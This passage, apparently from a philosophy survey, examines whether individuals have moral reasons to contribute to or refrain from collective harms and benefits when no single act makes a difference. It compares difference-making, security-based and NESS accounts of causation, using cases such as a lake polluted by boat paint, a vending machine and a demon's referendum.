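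She should clearly join the night shift. On the day shift, either three others will organise, which is enough without her, or no one else will, and she can't succeed alone. On the night shift, she has a 50 per cent chance of organising workers who would otherwise have had no union. Yet both efforts have a 50 per cent chance of success, and she would be one of four organisers in either if it succeeded. Nefsky's three factors therefore seem to give her about equally strong reasons to join either shift, assuming the two unions would do equal good.

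Nefsky could say the worker has an additional reason to choose the night shift, because she might make a difference there. Nefsky has never denied that making a difference matters, and she thinks the two kinds of reason can work together. This reply would give the right advice about which shift to join. But Nefsky's account would still imply that the worker had a reason to organise the day shift, where her work would be useless whatever happened. There she is like the donor in One Mechanism, since the help she needs from others will come all at once or not at all.

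Nye and colleagues propose to keep the idea of helping but measure how much an act helps by its chance of making a difference. A voter could then have a 50 per cent chance of helping, to a tiny degree, to elect the better candidate. They expect many people to find this a more compelling reason to vote than a remote chance of deciding the election. Nefsky rejects such a measure because she thinks one pint in Drops of Water has no chance of making a difference to anybody's suffering. Nye and colleagues reply that even if there is no sharp line between one level of suffering and the next, chances and benefits can be vague too, so a pint can still have an expected benefit.

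The measure also works after the event. An act that made no difference helped more if fewer things would have had to go differently for it to make one. A vote for the winner of a landslide therefore helped less than a vote for the winner of a close election, even if neither vote changed the result.

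## Making a harm more or less secure

Like Nye and colleagues, Gunnemyr and Touborg consider how much would have to go differently for an outcome to change. They propose that a person has a reason to do something if it makes a good outcome more secure, meaning roughly that more would have to be different for the outcome not to occur. She can have such a reason even if the outcome would have occurred without her, and even if it will not occur.

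The security of an outcome that occurs depends on how different the situation at the time of the act would have had to be, at least, for the outcome not to occur. The greater the difference needed, the more secure the outcome. An outcome that does not occur has negative security, which is further below zero the greater the difference needed for it to occur.

On this account, a reason always favours one act over another. A person who could do either A or B has a reason to do A rather than B if doing A would make some better outcome more secure and some worse outcome less secure than doing B would. A railway switch illustrates why both effects are required. The switch can send a train to the station quickly, send it there slowly or derail it. Setting the switch to slow makes a slow arrival more secure than setting it to fast would, but it does not make a derailment less secure, because in either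 position the switch is one move away from derailing the train. So there is no reason to choose slow over fast, although there is a reason to choose slow over derailing.

The account also needs a limit on which possibilities count. Gunnemyr and Touborg include every combination of the choices open to the people involved at the time of the act. They exclude anything that was not an option for anybody, and as a rule of thumb they hold fixed whatever does not depend on people's choices. (The rule does not settle what a donor in the desert should do if machines hold the other pints.)

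The idea comes from a theory of causation in Touborg's 2018 doctoral thesis. On that theory, a cause must make a difference to the security of its effect, and a genuine process must also connect the two. Gunnemyr and Touborg keep only the security condition, so on their view a person can have a reason to do something that would not cause anything good.

### How many people would have to act differently

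In the case called Nuclear Safety, two engineers both press a button to shut down a reactor, although one press would be enough. Because both press, a disaster would have happened only if both had acted differently. If only one had pressed, a change in her action alone would have been enough to cause it. Each engineer therefore makes the shutdown more secure by pressing, and has a reason to do so.

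Gunnemyr and Touborg adapt a case called The Lake from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson. Three people keep boats on a lake and can paint the hulls with a cheap toxic paint or a more expensive safe one. The lake's ecosystem can survive one toxic hull but not two. All three owners use the cheap paint, and the ecosystem collapses.

| Boats with toxic paint | Ecosystem | Owners who would have to choose differently to change the result |
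|---|---|---|
| 0 | Survives | 2 |
| 1 | Survives | 1 |
| 2 | Collapses | 1 |
| 3 | Collapses | 2 |

The ecosystem would have survived if two owners had used safe paint instead. If only one had, it would still have collapsed, but just one more change of paint would have saved it. So each owner had a reason to use safe paint. This holds whatever the others do, because one fewer toxic hull always makes survival more secure.

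Someone who thinks that only making a difference matters has to deny that the engineers or the boat owners had such reasons. She can soften this denial by pointing out that neither engineer knew what the other would do, so each had a subjective reason to press. But Gunnemyr and Touborg ask about objective reasons, which take all the facts into account.

A second rival view, which Braham and van Hees defend, requires actual causation, so that a person has a reason to do something if it would be a cause of a better outcome. This gives the engineers a reason, assuming that overdetermining acts can be causes. It gives the boat owners none, because with two toxic hulls already on the water, the ecosystem would not have survived even if an owner had used safe paint, so the safe paint would not have caused it to survive.

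The same counting works for Drops of Water. Suppose that 6,000 other donors pour, and that the men get full relief from 9,000 pints or more and no relief from 1,000 or fewer. If one more donor pours, full relief is 2,999 pints away rather than 3,000, and 5,001 donors rather than 5,000 would have to hold back to leave the men with no relief. The pint is a step towards relief wherever one draws these lines, just as a plane can fly towards a cloud that has no sharp edge.

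The account therefore requires only a clear moral difference between the two ends of the scale, even if no single drop eases anybody's thirst. Gunnemyr applies it to driving, arguing that one trip makes a future flood or drought more secure because fewer other emissions would then be needed for it to happen. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* uses the same approach for harms that may have no definite starting point.

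### Two players who have to match

On Nefsky's helping account, the engineers, the boat owners and the donors also have reasons to act, since each could help. Gunnemyr and Touborg class it as a third rival, on which merely possible causation is enough for a reason, and they think it gives people too many reasons. Their example is a game show called Coordination. Sally and her partner stand on opposite sides of a wall, and at a signal each either raises a hand or doesn't. They win a million dollars each if they match and nothing if they don't. Both raise their hands.

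Sally's partner clearly had a reason to raise his hand, and it seems equally clear that he had no reason to keep it down, since that would have lost them the money. But Sally might have kept her hand down, and then keeping his down would have helped them win. They might also have failed to win because too few hands stayed down. Keeping his hand down therefore meets Nefsky's conditions, which imply that he had a reason to do it.

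Nefsky could reply that once Sally's choice is fixed, her partner cannot help by keeping his hand down. But if Nefsky also held the other boat owners' choices fixed, using safe paint could not help to save the lake. Gunnemyr and Touborg avoid this dilemma because they start from what people actually do and use the other possibilities only to measure distance. Given that Sally raises her hand, her partner wins the money if he raises his and loses it if he doesn't, so winning is more secure if he raises his hand.

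| View | Reason to press in Nuclear Safety? | Reason to use safe paint in The Lake? | Reason to keep a hand down in Coordination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome depends on the act | No | No | No |
| Act would be a cause | Yes | No | No |
| Act could be a cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Act makes the outcome more secure | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row contains the verdicts that Gunnemyr and Touborg want, but the last one depends on both ways of winning being worth the same. Suppose the players each get a dollar more if they match with their hands down, and Sally raises hers as before. If her partner raises his hand too, both players would have to choose differently to win the larger prize. If he keeps it down, only Sally would have to. Keeping it down also makes the smaller prize less secure, because they no longer win it. By the definition, he has a reason to keep his hand down, even though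 they then win nothing. Gunnemyr and Touborg could call this an extremely weak reason, but Nefsky could try the same reply in the original game.

Gunnemyr and Touborg also disagree with Nefsky about causes that don't help. On their account, there is a reason to do anything that would cause a better outcome, so the driver who feeds a fully paid parking meter looks like a counterexample. They reply that her coins did not cause her to avoid a ticket. They think Nefsky counts the coins as a cause only because she assumes that if one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first always causes the third. This is the same assumption that caused trouble in the case of the boulder and the hiker.

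### If everyone does what she has reason to do

A sceptic can insist on a narrower range of possibilities. If we hold fixed that one engineer presses her button, no disaster is possible and the other has no reason to press hers. Gunnemyr and Touborg suggest that people's intuitions waver because they are torn between the narrower range and the wider one. Gunnemyr and Touborg prefer the wider range because of the principle of moral harmony, which says that if everyone involved does what she has reason to do, they will together reach the best outcome they can. So when the lake dies, at least one of the three owners must have failed to do what she had reason to do, and since they are all in the same position, all three must have failed.

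Feldman (2012), in *The principle of moral harmony*, argues that principles of this kind are false. One version has trouble with coordination cases. Suppose Sally raises her hand and her partner doesn't. He has a reason to raise his, and she has a reason to lower hers. If both had acted on those reasons, they would have swapped positions and still lost. Gunnemyr and Touborg reject this version too. Their own version concerns the reasons people have in the situation where they act. If the players had swapped, each would again have had a reason to do the opposite, so they would not all have been doing what they had reason to do.

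*What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert 2015) presents a harder case. Ann and Ben own factories on the same river. Each factory employs a hundred people, and another hundred downstream live by fishing. Waste from either factory would kill all the fish, but an owner who produces cleanly while the other pollutes will go out of business. Three hundred people keep their livelihoods if both owners produce cleanly, two hundred if both pollute, and one hundred if only one pollutes. Each owner would pollute whatever the other did, and each knows this about the other.

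The security account gives Ann reasons for both options. If Ben pollutes, two hundred people keep their livelihoods if Ann pollutes too, but only a hundred do if she produces cleanly, so she has a reason to pollute. She also has a reason to produce cleanly, because doing so would make the second-best outcome less secure and leave the best outcome one changed choice away rather than two. Ben is in the same position. If both pollute, each has done something they had a reason to do, but the result is still worse than it could have been.

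Moral harmony survives in a weak sense, since each owner also failed to do something there was a reason to do. But if Ann has most reason to protect her workers' jobs, and Ben has most reason to protect his, then everyone can do what they have most reason to do without reaching the best outcome. The principle gives the boat owners a reason to use safe paint, but it does not guarantee that people who weigh all their reasons correctly will reach the best outcome.

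Pinkert offers another way to explain what went wrong. He thinks that when informed people needlessly produce a bad outcome together, something about some of them must be morally objectionable. He warns consequentialists not to defend this claim by saying that morality is about the difference people make together, because anyone who judges acts one at a time denies that. He instead treats the claim as an attractive condition for any moral theory. In his view, Ann is at fault because she would have polluted even if Ben had produced cleanly, but she doesn't act wrongly by polluting. A defender of difference-making could likewise fault the boat owners for what they would have done if the others had chosen differently, without accepting that any of them had a reason to use safe paint.

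Forcehimes and Semrau (2015) object in *The Difference We Make* that Pinkert's demands on acts and on character can conflict. Suppose a man is about to kill twenty children and will release nineteen if a passer-by kills one. Killing the child might be the best act, but it could harden the passer-by so much that she acts badly in future. They also doubt that the factory case poses a problem. Ann's stubbornness is harmless only if Ben is already stubborn, and his is harmless only if she is, so neither can excuse the other. The fault may lie in some earlier choice that made one of them stubborn, which an ordinary consequentialist can condemn. A group can fail to do its best even when each member does hers. *Cooperation, 'Ought Morally', and Principles of Moral Harmony* also argues that such cases are no reason to abandon the view that each person should do her best.

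### Reasons of unknown strength

Gunnemyr and Touborg deliberately set aside how strong these reasons are, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants advice. Parfit's rescuer can save K's arm or go to J, whose life somebody else will certainly save. Because that other person could still choose not to, going to J makes J's survival more secure, which gives the rescuer a reason to go. He also has a reason to save K's arm, but without a measure of strength the account cannot explain why he should save the arm even though J's life matters more.

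Every pint poured in the desert moves relief by one step, so counting steps can't explain why the reason to pour seems stronger in some cases than in others. Suppose the other 9,999 donors all pour and 9,000 pints are enough. One more pint then means that 1,001 people, rather than 1,000, would have to hold back to deprive the men of full relief. Pouring it seems much less urgent than pouring a pint when relief is one pint away. Nefsky at least offers some guidance, since on her view reasons to help are weaker when the outcome is nearly settled.

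In their worked cases, Gunnemyr and Touborg simply count people, which also ignores how likely those people are to change their minds. Their official definition, though, measures overall similarity, so a determined polluter's change of heart might count as a bigger departure than a hesitant one's. They can't just replace security with probability, because they assume that the laws of nature are deterministic, in which case an act raises the probability of an outcome only if the outcome depends on it.

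The philosopher Frank Hindriks (2022) gives more weight to people's unwillingness, holding that a person has an obligation to contribute only if the prospect of success is good enough. Gunnemyr and Touborg reply that a similar view about reasons would imply that if all three boat owners are unwilling to use safe paint, none of them has a reason to use it. On that view, the lake would die without anyone failing to do what she had reason to do.

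Hindriks has since objected that their approach, applied to obligations, is too flexible and gives the wrong verdicts about people who are firmly unwilling to act. It is certainly flexible, since considering a narrower range of possibilities reverses the verdict in Nuclear Safety. In a talk, *Can Harmless Actions Be Impermissible for Reasons of Harm?*, Hindriks (2023) outlined an alternative, on which morality protects people by keeping the probability of harm below a threshold. In *Securing obligations*, Gunnemyr and Touborg (2024) answer his objections and argue that his view gives counterintuitive verdicts in cases of pre-emption and when the probability of harm is low.

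## Whether these accounts count too many contributors

An account needs a loose standard for what counts as a cause if it is to make each of seven polluters a cause of one poisoned river. Critics say that such accounts are too loose, because they also count people who plainly had no part in an outcome, or whose part has no moral importance. Philosophers call this fault overgeneration.

The people who might be wrongly counted as contributors can be very different. One adds a coin to a sum of money that would buy just as much without it. Another puts one per cent of a lethal dose of poison into a drink that already contains a full dose. A third did something long ago that was necessary for the outcome, as a murderer's great-grandmother did by having a child. A rule that excludes the person who adds the coin may well still count the great-grandmother as a contributor.

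### A quarter towards three granola bars

Nefsky's vending machine example is a clear case of a useless addition. Granola bars cost four dollars and the machine gives no change, so adding the quarter buys no extra bars, whether or not the walkers with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills put them in.

| Bills in the machine | Bars without the quarter | Bars with the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
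| $5 | 1 | 1 |
| $10 | 2 | 2 |
| $15 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose both bills and the quarter go in. On the NESS test, the quarter helped to cause the purchase of three bars, which cost $12, if it was a necessary element of some set of contributions that was enough to buy them. If only whole contributions can go into the set, there is no such set, so the quarter was not a cause. The quarter is not enough with either bill alone, since it makes $10.25 with the ten and $5.25 with the five. All three contributions together are enough, but the two bills would be enough without the quarter.

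Wright, however, also allows us to count only part of a contribution. He counted the polluter who discharged thirteen units as a cause by describing the other polluter's fifteen units as "at least one unit". In the same way, we can say that the two walkers with bills put in at least $11.75. That buys two bars, and adding the quarter makes $12, which buys three, so the quarter now counts as a cause.

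Ingeborg Puppe, a German law professor who independently arrived at much the same test, rejects this step. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, illustrate their disagreement with a vote. Suppose a motion needs twenty votes, and one person casts twenty in favour and another casts ten. Wright thinks both people caused the motion to pass, because it cannot matter causally who supplied which votes. Puppe thinks only the first did, because the first person's votes were enough by themselves and the second person's were not. If a larger contribution may not be split, the quarter does not count.

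Counting only whole contributions does not reliably prevent overgeneration, because the quarter's status then depends on how the other walkers happen to divide up their money. Suppose four walkers contribute $10, $2.50, $1.75 and 25 cents. The first, third and fourth contributions total exactly $12, and without the quarter they total $11.75, so the quarter still counts as a cause. Yet the four walkers put in $14.50 altogether, and three bars would still drop if they had put in $14.25. If the third walker had brought $1.50, the quarter would not have counted as a cause, because no sufficient set would have needed it.

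The verdict about the four walkers isn't entirely arbitrary. If the walker with $2.50 had kept her money, the quarter would have bought the third bar, so its owner had some reason to put it in while that walker was still deciding. But the same verdict can follow in the original case for no good reason. Suppose the five dollars arrives as twenty quarters instead of a bill, and each coin is a separate contribution. The ten-dollar bill, seven of those coins and the third walker's quarter make $12, so the third walker's quarter qualifies again, even though the form of the money has nothing to do with who fed the hikers.

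Wright's reading is therefore more consistent, but it means that the quarter always counts as a cause. How serious a problem this is depends on what one wants a list of causes for. Nefsky claims that the quarter is useless, but on her own account something useless can still be a cause. She also imagines a fourth person, with no money, who asks to hold the granola bars for a moment before passing them to the hikers. He would be part of how the hikers actually got their food, but he would have done nothing to help them.

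### The rescuer in the canal

Useless additions are a more serious problem for anyone who thinks that taking part in a harm is itself a reason against an act. Wieland and van Oeveren hold that people have a reason not to add to the underlying dimension of a harm that a group is causing. Nefsky tests this with a case called Locks. Powers, who can't swim, is wading through a canal in knee-deep water while Dr. Evil and his henchman Mustafa open the locks to drown him. A passer-by gets into the water to try to rescue him. Her body raises the water level imperceptibly, and Nefsky stipulates that this could not make things worse for Powers.

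The rising water threatens to drown Powers, and the rescuer has added to its level. Wieland and van Oeveren's principle therefore implies that she is taking part in the attempt to kill him and has a reason to stay on the bank. They could say that the chance of saving his life outweighs this reason, but Nefsky replies that there is no such reason, and it is hard to disagree with her. Wieland's later appeal to what an act expresses doesn't help, because someone who swims out to save a man is not expressing indifference to him.

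Wright's looser descriptions lead to an equally awkward result. If Powers drowns in water well above his head, the locks let in at least enough water to bring the level to just below the depth that would drown him, and the rescuer's body raises it the rest of the way. Under the NESS test, she is therefore one of the causes of his death. Wright can reply that being a cause does not make her responsible. Wieland and van Oeveren cannot give this reply on their original view, because that view treats participation as the source of the reason.

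Perhaps these accounts need a more carefully chosen underlying dimension. A reviewer of Nefsky's paper suggested that in the vending machine case the dimension should be food, not money, because the quarter adds no food. Nefsky answers that this would make the view fail in the cases it was meant for. If the walkers must change the amount of food, then drivers must presumably change the temperature of the planet, and adding greenhouse gas to the atmosphere would no longer be enough. Besides, someone can add food without relieving anybody's hunger, as when two walkers each give the hikers a cup of rice and a third gives a hundredth of a grain.

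Nefsky instead requires that the outcome still be open, and that it could fail to come about for lack of acts of the relevant type. This works well when a machine is certain to fill the water cart whatever the donors do, but less well in the canal case. Powers's fate is open when the rescuer enters the water, and he may survive because the water doesn't rise far enough. If the relevant type of act is raising the water level, her entry meets Nefsky's conditions for an act that could help to drown him. Nefsky would reject this result, but to avoid it she needs a narrower type of act or some further condition. In the paper that introduces Locks, she calls it an open question what exactly makes a contribution non-superfluous.

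Gunnemyr and Touborg's account of security does better here, at least if we count people as they do in their own examples. Once both bills are in the machine, the hikers would lose a bar if just one of the two walkers had held back, with or without the quarter. So the quarter doesn't make the third bar more secure. The rescuer's body also doesn't affect how many of the villains would have to relent for Powers to live.

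### How small is too small

In law, the objection that these accounts count too many contributors is about who has to pay. Weigand (2019), a practising lawyer, attacks the Third Restatement's causal sets in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*. A comment in the Restatement counts each of the seven polluters as a cause. Weigand objects that this allows a court to find causation when a defendant's conduct was neither necessary for the harm nor enough to produce it, and that it dilutes the connection between act and harm that liability requires. The comment also goes beyond the rule it is supposed to explain, which covers only acts that would each have been a but-for cause if the others had not occurred.

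The point about the wording is good. The moral argument is weaker, because it assumes what is in dispute. Weigand says that nobody should pay for a harm that their conduct did not cause. Wright would agree, but the two disagree about whether the seven polluters caused the harm.

The Restatement has its own safeguard, which Weigand describes. A defendant is not liable if her negligence made only a trivial contribution to a causal set and the harm was overdetermined. Suppose a landowner carelessly lets a little water escape, and it joins a great deal of run-off from the spring rains and damages a neighbour's property. She does not have to pay if the run-off would have done the damage anyway, but she does if the damage would not have happened without her water, however little of it there was.

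Wright doesn't object to an exception for trivial contributions as a limit on liability, but he doesn't think it has anything to do with causation. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, he proposed a legal rule under which any part of the actual causal story counts, "no matter how minimal".

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, gives a reason not to require a contribution to be a minimum size before it counts as a cause. Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison, and Jane gives him some too. Most people would not want to call Jane a cause of his death if she gives him one per cent of a dose, but they would not want to deny it if she gives him 99 per cent. Drawing a line between these amounts leads to a sorites paradox, since one more speck of poison never seems to be enough to turn someone who isn't a cause into one who is. Dyrkolbotn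 concludes that it is better to say that Jane contributed in both cases. A tiny amount can also be decisive, since Jane's one per cent would have killed Bob if Julie had given him only 99 per cent of a dose.

Judging contributions by size also ranks the philosophers' cases the wrong way round. The quarter is one sixty-first of the money in the machine, whereas a donor's pint is one ten-thousandth of the water in the cart, so any cut-off high enough to exclude the quarter also excludes all ten thousand donors. The Restatement's exception avoids this by comparing a contribution with the others in its set, so that one pint among many equal pints is not trivial. But then a small polluter can stop counting as a contributor because a much larger one starts polluting upstream. That is uncomfortably like the fault that led people to abandon the but-for test, under which a sixth factory stops the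 first five from being causes.

### Barometers, bridges and a blue shirt

Fumerton and Kress have a more basic objection, unrelated to size. An outcome can follow by the laws of nature from things that did not cause it. In the right conditions, a rapid fall in a barometer may guarantee a storm without causing it. Similarly, the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun together guarantee the height of the pole but don't cause it. This objection prompted Wright to distinguish lawful from causal sufficiency.

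The objection also affects pre-emption. In one of Wright's examples, a ship can't reach port on time because a collapsed bridge blocks the channel. A second bridge has also collapsed further up. Wright says that the second bridge was not a cause of the delay, because a fallen bridge delays only the ships that reach it. Fumerton and Kress answer that the second bridge blocked the only route to the port and the ship was below it. Those facts and the laws of nature entail that the ship did not arrive on time. So there was a sufficient set, and the collapse of the second bridge was a necessary element of it.

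These accounts can even count the colour of a man's shirt as a contributor to the fire in his basement. Suppose he is wearing a blue shirt, and some set of conditions, N, was enough to start the fire. Then either he is not wearing a blue shirt or N holds. This either-or fact doesn't guarantee a fire, because it would also be true of anyone in a white shirt. But if we add the fact that he is wearing a blue shirt, it follows that N holds, and therefore that there is a fire. The two facts together form a sufficient set, and the shirt is a necessary element of it. Fumerton and Kress can fix this by ruling out any set in which one member contains a smaller sufficient set.

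To handle the barometer and the bridge, Wright has to make a bigger change and require causal sufficiency, which he says he had always meant. But Fumerton and Kress point out that he set out to explain what causation is, and that an explanation relying on causal sufficiency comes close to "defining causation as causation". They allow that such an account could still be useful.

A theorist can also stop using laws of nature to identify causes. According to Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore does this and holds that people simply recognise causation when they see it. Wright complains that this relies too heavily on intuition, and specifically on Moore's. Moore's view would certainly exclude the barometer, but if two people disagreed about whether the quarter was a cause, neither could give the other a reason to change their mind.

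### Great-grandmothers and other remote causes

The legal scholar Jane Stapleton points out that an assassin could not have shot the President if the assassin's great-grandmother had never had a child. Hart and Honoré refused to count conditions like this as causes because they thought the connection was too much a matter of logic, like the connection between being a widow and having been married. At first they also refused to count a driver's speeding if it only brought her to the scene of an accident at the wrong moment, but they gave this up after Mackie criticised it. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush* Wright rejects all such restrictions, so for him the great-grandmother is among the causes of the President's death.

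Counting omissions makes the list of contributors much longer. Fumerton and Kress imagine a railway switchman who fails to pull a switch, so that two trains collide. His failure was enough for the collision only because nobody was watching over him. If Bill Gates had been carefully monitoring him, the accident would not have happened. Gates's doing something else is therefore as much a necessary element of the sufficient set as the switchman's failure, and the same goes for everybody else who might have been watching.

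The but-for test gives exactly the same results as the NESS test in these cases, so the problem is not unique to the NESS test. Without the great-grandmother's child there would have been no assassin, and if Gates had been at the switchman's elbow, there would have been no collision. Some defenders of the but-for test describe a harm in complete detail, which makes the test count even more contributors. If a bullet and a dose of poison kill a man at the same moment, they say, he would not have died in precisely that way without the bullet. But as Fumerton and Kress observe, a pedestrian walking nearby exerts a slight gravitational pull on the bullet, so the man would not have died in precisely that way without the pedestrian either.

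Requiring the outcome to be open doesn't exclude the great-grandmother, since nothing about the President's death was settled when she had her baby. It seems more sensible to accept a wide notion of causation and then narrow it. In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, McDonnell argues that philosophers have conflated two notions of cause, one that ignores what people find relevant and one that takes it into account. The great-grandmother is a cause in the first sense but hardly ever in the second.

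Lawyers have long done this kind of narrowing. In another of Fumerton and Kress's examples, somebody recklessly throws a stone that stuns a bird. The bird falls into a smokestack, catches fire, recovers, flies off and drops dead into a fireworks factory. The explosion shakes a flowerpot from a windowsill ten blocks away, and the pot lands on the plaintiff's head. The stone was plainly a cause of the injury, but the thrower would not be liable, because nobody could have foreseen the injury. The Third Restatement reaches similar results by asking whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct wrongful. This test excludes the great-grandmother and Bill Gates even more easily, because neither did anything wrong. Fumerton and Kress think it was foolish ever to expect the facts about causation alone to settle who is liable. Those facts still matter, because a defendant who was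 not a cause of the harm escapes liability, however badly she behaved.

This is a good answer for remote conditions, but it has a significant consequence for useless additions. If the quarter, the rescuer's body and the donor's pint are all contributions, then the fact that an act contributes cannot by itself be a reason for or against doing it. Something else has to explain why the donor should pour and why the rescuer is permitted to swim.

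The NESS test was designed to avoid asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's act, but one of the law's limits on liability brings that question back. Wright and Puppe explain that a defendant is usually not liable if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway because of something for which nobody was legally responsible. A factory whose waste helped to kill the fish in a river may therefore pay nothing if a natural seepage of poison would have killed them anyway.

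## Whether contribution matters when the outcome is unchanged

Even if all seven polluters helped to poison the river, we can ask why each one's contribution matters when any six of them would have poisoned it anyway. Chappell raises this question about Goldman's voters in *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015). He accepts that every vote for the winner of a landslide contributed to the victory, but doubts that this gives anyone much reason to vote.

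Chappell imagines an evil but trustworthy demon who holds a referendum on destroying the world. The demon will destroy it unless at least fifty people vote against, but he will also torture a puppy for each vote against. A voter with X-ray vision can see that fifty votes against are already in the box. She clearly shouldn't add another, since it would do no good and a puppy would suffer. Chappell thinks the case still works if all she would lose by voting is a lollipop.

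This is awkward for anyone who values contributing for its own sake. If contributing has value, contributing to something important should presumably be worth more than contributing to something trivial. Hardly anything is more important than the survival of the world, yet a lollipop is worth more than an unnecessary contribution to it. Chappell concludes that the value of an unnecessary contribution is negligible. Dividing the credit among the voters doesn't avoid the problem, because even a fifty-first of the credit for saving the world ought to be worth more than a lollipop.

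Goldman can't easily reply that the last vote comes too late to contribute. He treats votes as simultaneous, and the NESS test counts this one as a cause, since together with any forty-nine of the others it makes up the fifty that the demon requires. (Tuck, who counts only the votes that first settle a result, could give this reply.)

A more promising reply seems to be that the argument is about a good outcome, and that harms are different. Suppose the demon will destroy the world if fifty people vote for its destruction, fifty already have, and he is giving a lollipop to anyone who joins them. Voting for destruction to get a lollipop changes nothing, but it seems much worse than abstaining in the original referendum to keep a lollipop. Chappell could agree, since he accepts that people who contribute unnecessarily to bad effects may well be acting badly. He denies only that the contribution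 is what makes their acts bad.

### Ten people and a boulder

Suppose ten people push a boulder off a hill and it crushes the people below, although any five of them could have moved it. None of the ten made a difference. If that meant none of them contributed, it would be hard to say who killed the victims, since nobody else was pushing. Barry (2019) says in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* that each of the ten contributed, because each was one of the people who actually brought about the deaths.

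Since Chappell could accept this too, Barry also has to show that contributing matters, which he does by asking what contributors owe. In his example, ten people, acting separately, harm a woman called Sally, and any seven would have been enough. Sally can't lose her claim to compensation just because ten people harmed her instead of seven. So the ten owe her compensation, which in practice means each of them has to pay. But forcing people to pay when they have done nothing wrong normally violates their rights, so each of the ten seems to have done wrong.

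He makes a parallel argument about self-defence. If the only way to save Sally were to use force against the ten, a rescuer could permissibly impose much higher costs on them than on innocent bystanders. This would be hard to explain if none of them was about to do anything wrong.

A sceptic might answer that each of the ten did wrong in some other way, perhaps by risking Sally's life. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, suggest similar answers for the sceptic. People can rarely be sure that an act will make no difference, and they may still condemn a usually harmful kind of act in the rare case where it is harmless. To set such doubts aside, Barry and Øverland use an example in which everyone knows all the facts.

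Fifty-one people, including Tom, shovel garden waste into a lake until the water covers a small island and drowns Robinson, who lives there. In one version, Robinson would have lived if Tom had kept his waste at home. In a second, the other fifty loads are enough to drown him. In a third, Tom adds his waste after Robinson is already dead. Barry and Øverland think that Tom has a reason not to add his waste in the second version but, as far as Robinson is concerned, no reason in the third. The sceptic, who denies that contribution matters when the outcome is unchanged, has to treat these two versions alike, even though Tom may be helping to drown Robinson only in the second.

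They do not rely on the NESS test, because they think it would count as a cause a rock that flies through a window just after another rock has broken it. (Wright would deny this, for the same reason he excludes the late fire.) Instead, they hold that the strength of Tom's reason depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely he is to be one of the people who actually bring it about. If forty loads are enough, the loads arrive one at a time, and Tom doesn't know his place in the order, his chance of being among the first forty is forty in fifty-one, or about 78 per cent. Oddly, each extra person with a shovel slightly weakens everybody else's reason to stop.

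Barry and Øverland also think that this reason is weaker than the reason against an act that would make a difference. Suppose Tom points a revolver with fifty-one chambers and one bullet at a man's head and pulls the trigger. This seems much worse than being one of fifty-one people who shoot at him when one shot is enough to kill. Tom's chance of being the killer may be the same in both cases, but the revolver case is the only one in which the man might have lived if Tom had done nothing.

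Barry tests the strength of the reason by adding Susan, who is about to tip her waste into a river. She knows that other people's waste will poison Sally whatever she does. It seems that Susan may tip in her own if that would let her save two strangers' lives. If her waste were needed to kill Sally, she could not justify tipping it in even to save them. Sally could then complain that she would have been fine if Susan had not been there, which is not true when the others' waste is enough. Even then, Susan can't justify tipping in her waste just to save herself a trip to the town dump. Saving her job might be a good enough justification, though Barry thinks she would still owe Sally compensation.

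Polkamp (2019), in *Individual contributions to collective harm*, asks why it should be wrong to belong to the set of people who cause a harm. It does not follow that each member acts wrongly if the set does. Barry and Øverland could point out that Tom's waste may drown Robinson a few minutes sooner, but then Tom does make a difference. In large-scale harms such as climate change, any such difference may be too small to matter. One pleasure drive might make a drought hotter by an infinitesimal fraction of a degree at most.

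Barry concedes that a set of people can act wrongly without it following that each member did, so he relies on his arguments about compensation and force. Anyone who doubts that each member acted wrongly has to explain why Sally can demand payment from ten people if none of them wronged her. But these arguments don't prove that contributing is what was wrong, and the law sometimes makes people pay for harms that were nobody's fault.

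### George and the weapons laboratory

The outcome of the demon's referendum is already certain when the voter reaches the booth, whereas the outcome in Parfit's desert is still open. If Nefsky is right that open and inevitable outcomes raise separate problems, the referendum doesn't show that the donors have no reason to pour. Chappell favours Donald Regan's view that people should be ready to cooperate with anyone else who is willing, to get the best result they can together. A donor with that attitude would pour in her pint if enough others were willing to pour in theirs.

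In one of Nefsky's examples of an inevitable harm, George is offered a job doing weapons research that a less scrupulous rival will do if George turns the job down. Many people think he has a strong reason to refuse, whether or not he should refuse all things considered. Nefsky observes that this is puzzling only because the harm will happen anyway. If refusing might prevent it, nobody would wonder why he had a reason to refuse.

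Her account of helping is not meant to solve this problem, but Barry suggests an answer. If Jill shoots Bob, she harms him even if Andy's shot would have hit him had hers missed. George would be in Jill's position, since he would do the research that his rival would otherwise have done. So he has a reason to refuse, but it is the weaker kind, which other people's safety can override. If George would work more slowly than his rival and the delay would save lives, he is like Susan when she can save two strangers, and it seems permissible for him to take the job. If he only wants a slightly better salary, he is more like Susan when she wants to avoid a trip to the dump.

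### What blame requires

Suppose George takes the job and his weapons kill people. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) set three conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome, meaning that the person can properly be praised or blamed for it. The person must have chosen the act autonomously, the act must have been a cause of the outcome, and the person must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They use the NESS test for causation and assume that people know what each combination of choices would lead to, but not what others will choose.

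Braham and van Hees argue that someone who couldn't have prevented an outcome may still have had an opportunity to do otherwise. They give the example of two snipers who shoot a man at the same time. The second sniper was going to shoot whatever happened, so the first could not have saved the victim. But the first could have avoided being a cause of the death, and Braham and van Hees require only that kind of alternative.

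They make this precise by giving each option an avoidance potential, which is the number of combinations of choices the other people might realistically make in which someone who took that option would not be a cause of the outcome. The second sniper is certain to shoot, so there is only one combination to consider. The first sniper is a cause of the death if he also shoots but not if he holds his fire, so shooting has an avoidance potential of 0 and holding fire has an avoidance potential of 1. A person is responsible if he was a cause and had a reasonable option with a higher avoidance potential, so the first sniper is responsible. By the same reasoning, two factories that each dump enough poison to kill the fish are both responsible, and there is no responsibility gap, as long as it was reasonable to expect each of them not to dump it.

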